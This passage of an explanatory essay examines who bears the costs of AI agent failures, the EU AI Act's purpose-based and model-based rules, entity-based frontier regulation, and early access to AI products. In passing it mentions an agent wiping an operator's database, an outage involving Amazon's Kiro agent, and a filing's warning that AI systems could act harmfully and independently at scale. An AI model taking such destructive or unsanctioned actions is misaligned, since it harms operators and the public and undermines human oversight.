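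Accounts from a few anonymous engineers can't establish how common skipped reviews are, and CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells code review. The closed leaderboard is better evidence, because Amazon had no interest in advertising the problem. Amazon pays for its own computing power and suffers from its own outages, and it corrected both mistakes, closing the leaderboard and requiring a second person's approval after the interruption that involved Kiro. So the incentives don't always weaken limits, though in both cases Amazon acted only after something had gone wrong.

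### Who pays for a failure

Amazon's corrections were in its own interest. That isn't true of every check. If a check costs *c* a year and prevents harm worth *H*, and the company would bear a share *s* of that harm, then the check saves the company money only if

s × H > c.

Suppose a review of an agent's delivery routes costs a company $50,000 a year and prevents $200,000 of harm. The review is worthwhile overall, but it saves the company money only if more than a quarter of the harm would fall on the company. If more than three quarters would fall on tired drivers and people waiting for medicine, a company that looked only at its own costs would drop the review.

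An operator bears most of the loss when an agent wipes the operator's own database, but Amazon bore only a small share of the loss from many of the injuries in its warehouses. With a broad assistant, the developer's share could be close to zero. If bad advice costs 100,000 people $50 each, the total is $5 million, but hardly any of them would sue over $50, and many would never learn that the advice was wrong. They also have no easy way to discover that others had the same trouble, whereas the operator of a narrow tool chose it, has a contract and can keep records of what it did.

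The largest harms are a problem for both kinds of deployment. Anthropic warned investors in a filing that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Victims would bear any losses that neither the insurers nor the company could cover, so *s* falls as the harm grows. The filing also lists the risk that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

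A prospectus describes such events mainly as threats to the business. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. That would inform people, but it wouldn't change who pays when such events occur.

Courts could change who pays for harm caused by AI agents, but it is not yet known how they will rule. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic expects that it may face claims over harm its agents cause while acting for users. It is uncertain who would be responsible and whether Anthropic's contracts would protect it. Holding developers responsible for agents' actions would give them a reason to limit what agents can do by default, while holding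 customers responsible would give customers the stronger reason to keep their checks on agents.

### Rules about purposes and rules about models

Regulators can base duties on a system's purpose or on the model it uses, and the EU's AI Act does both. It lists high-risk purposes, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Examples include sorting CVs, marking exams and assessing loans (Euronews, 2025). The Act separately sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

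In July 2026 the EU delayed the first set of rules through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley says came into force on 27 July. The delay should give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, would still gain its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment expands that role.

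| | High-risk purposes | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the duties** | The system's intended purpose | The model's generality, with stricter duties for the most capable |
| **Main duties** | Risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight | Documentation; for the most capable, also testing and incident reports |
| **Enforcement** | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products | From 2 August 2026 |

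The EU can enforce duties on the developer of a frontier model 16 months before it can enforce the high-risk rules against a company that sells a narrow program for ranking job applicants. Laws on discrimination and personal data already apply to that program.

Once both sets of rules apply, a modest narrow product may face more of them than its developer expects. The Act's employment category covers software that allocates tasks on the basis of people's behaviour or personal traits. That probably includes rostering software that gives fewer shifts to people who often call in sick, but probably not software that considers only staff availability. A manager could also ask a general assistant to draw up the roster, even if its developer never offered it for that purpose. Under the Act, a company that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties, so these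 may pass from the developer to the warehouse.

Medical law similarly gives developers a reason to make narrow claims about broad products, which is almost the reverse of starting narrow. In both the EU and the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, which regulators judge from labels, instructions and advertising. A company that sells a diagnosis program has to show that the program is safe and works. A company that offers a general assistant, with a note that it doesn't give medical advice, may get questions about the same symptoms from far more people without needing approval. How often developers act on this incentive is unknown. Their marketing is still constrained, because a company that advertises its assistant as a diagnostician has stated a medical purpose.

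*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares rules about how AI is used with rules about AI models. Supporters of rules about uses want developers to be free to experiment, while supporters of rules about models want to place the burden on a few developers and leave everyone else free to use the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan find that rules about uses can discourage companies from adopting AI by making compliance expensive, which indirectly burdens developers. They also find that rules about models need a test for which models to cover, and that the usual test, the amount of computing used in training, is a poor proxy for danger.

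Their main example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The state's governor vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI's o1 models, released around that time, improved largely through reinforcement learning and by spending longer on each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. The software around a model also affects what it can do, which a threshold based on training calculations can't measure.

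Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI, identified by something like their annual spending on AI research. A developer choosing a first deployment couldn't escape such rules by describing its product differently, and the rules could also cover its own staff's use of a model before release. But they wouldn't help a job applicant unfairly rejected by a small recruitment firm's program. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave narrow systems aside and accept that rules about uses and models still have a role.

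### Who gets the benefits first

A narrow start could also be unfair to companies that have to wait. If a developer gives its best routing agent to two large delivery companies for a year, those companies can cut their prices and take customers from smaller firms. The first members of Project Glasswing were also mostly large technology companies. Developers already depend heavily on a few big firms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic.

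Broad release gives small firms the same model on the same day as large ones, and advertising pays for access for people who couldn't afford a subscription. But fraudsters and hackers also get the model that day. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. If that share held for the first nine months, it amounts to roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The figure covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't measure the amount of dangerous use, but it shows that Anthropic often discovers violations only after the customer has paid.

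A developer can avoid much of this unfairness by offering a narrow product to everyone who wants it. Few people could do much harm with a route planner, so there is no safety reason to limit it to two delivery companies. The developer of a model that finds flaws in other people's software does have good reason to choose the first users carefully. But because those users gain an advantage, the developer also has reason to keep the restricted period short and to include hospitals and small software projects from the beginning.
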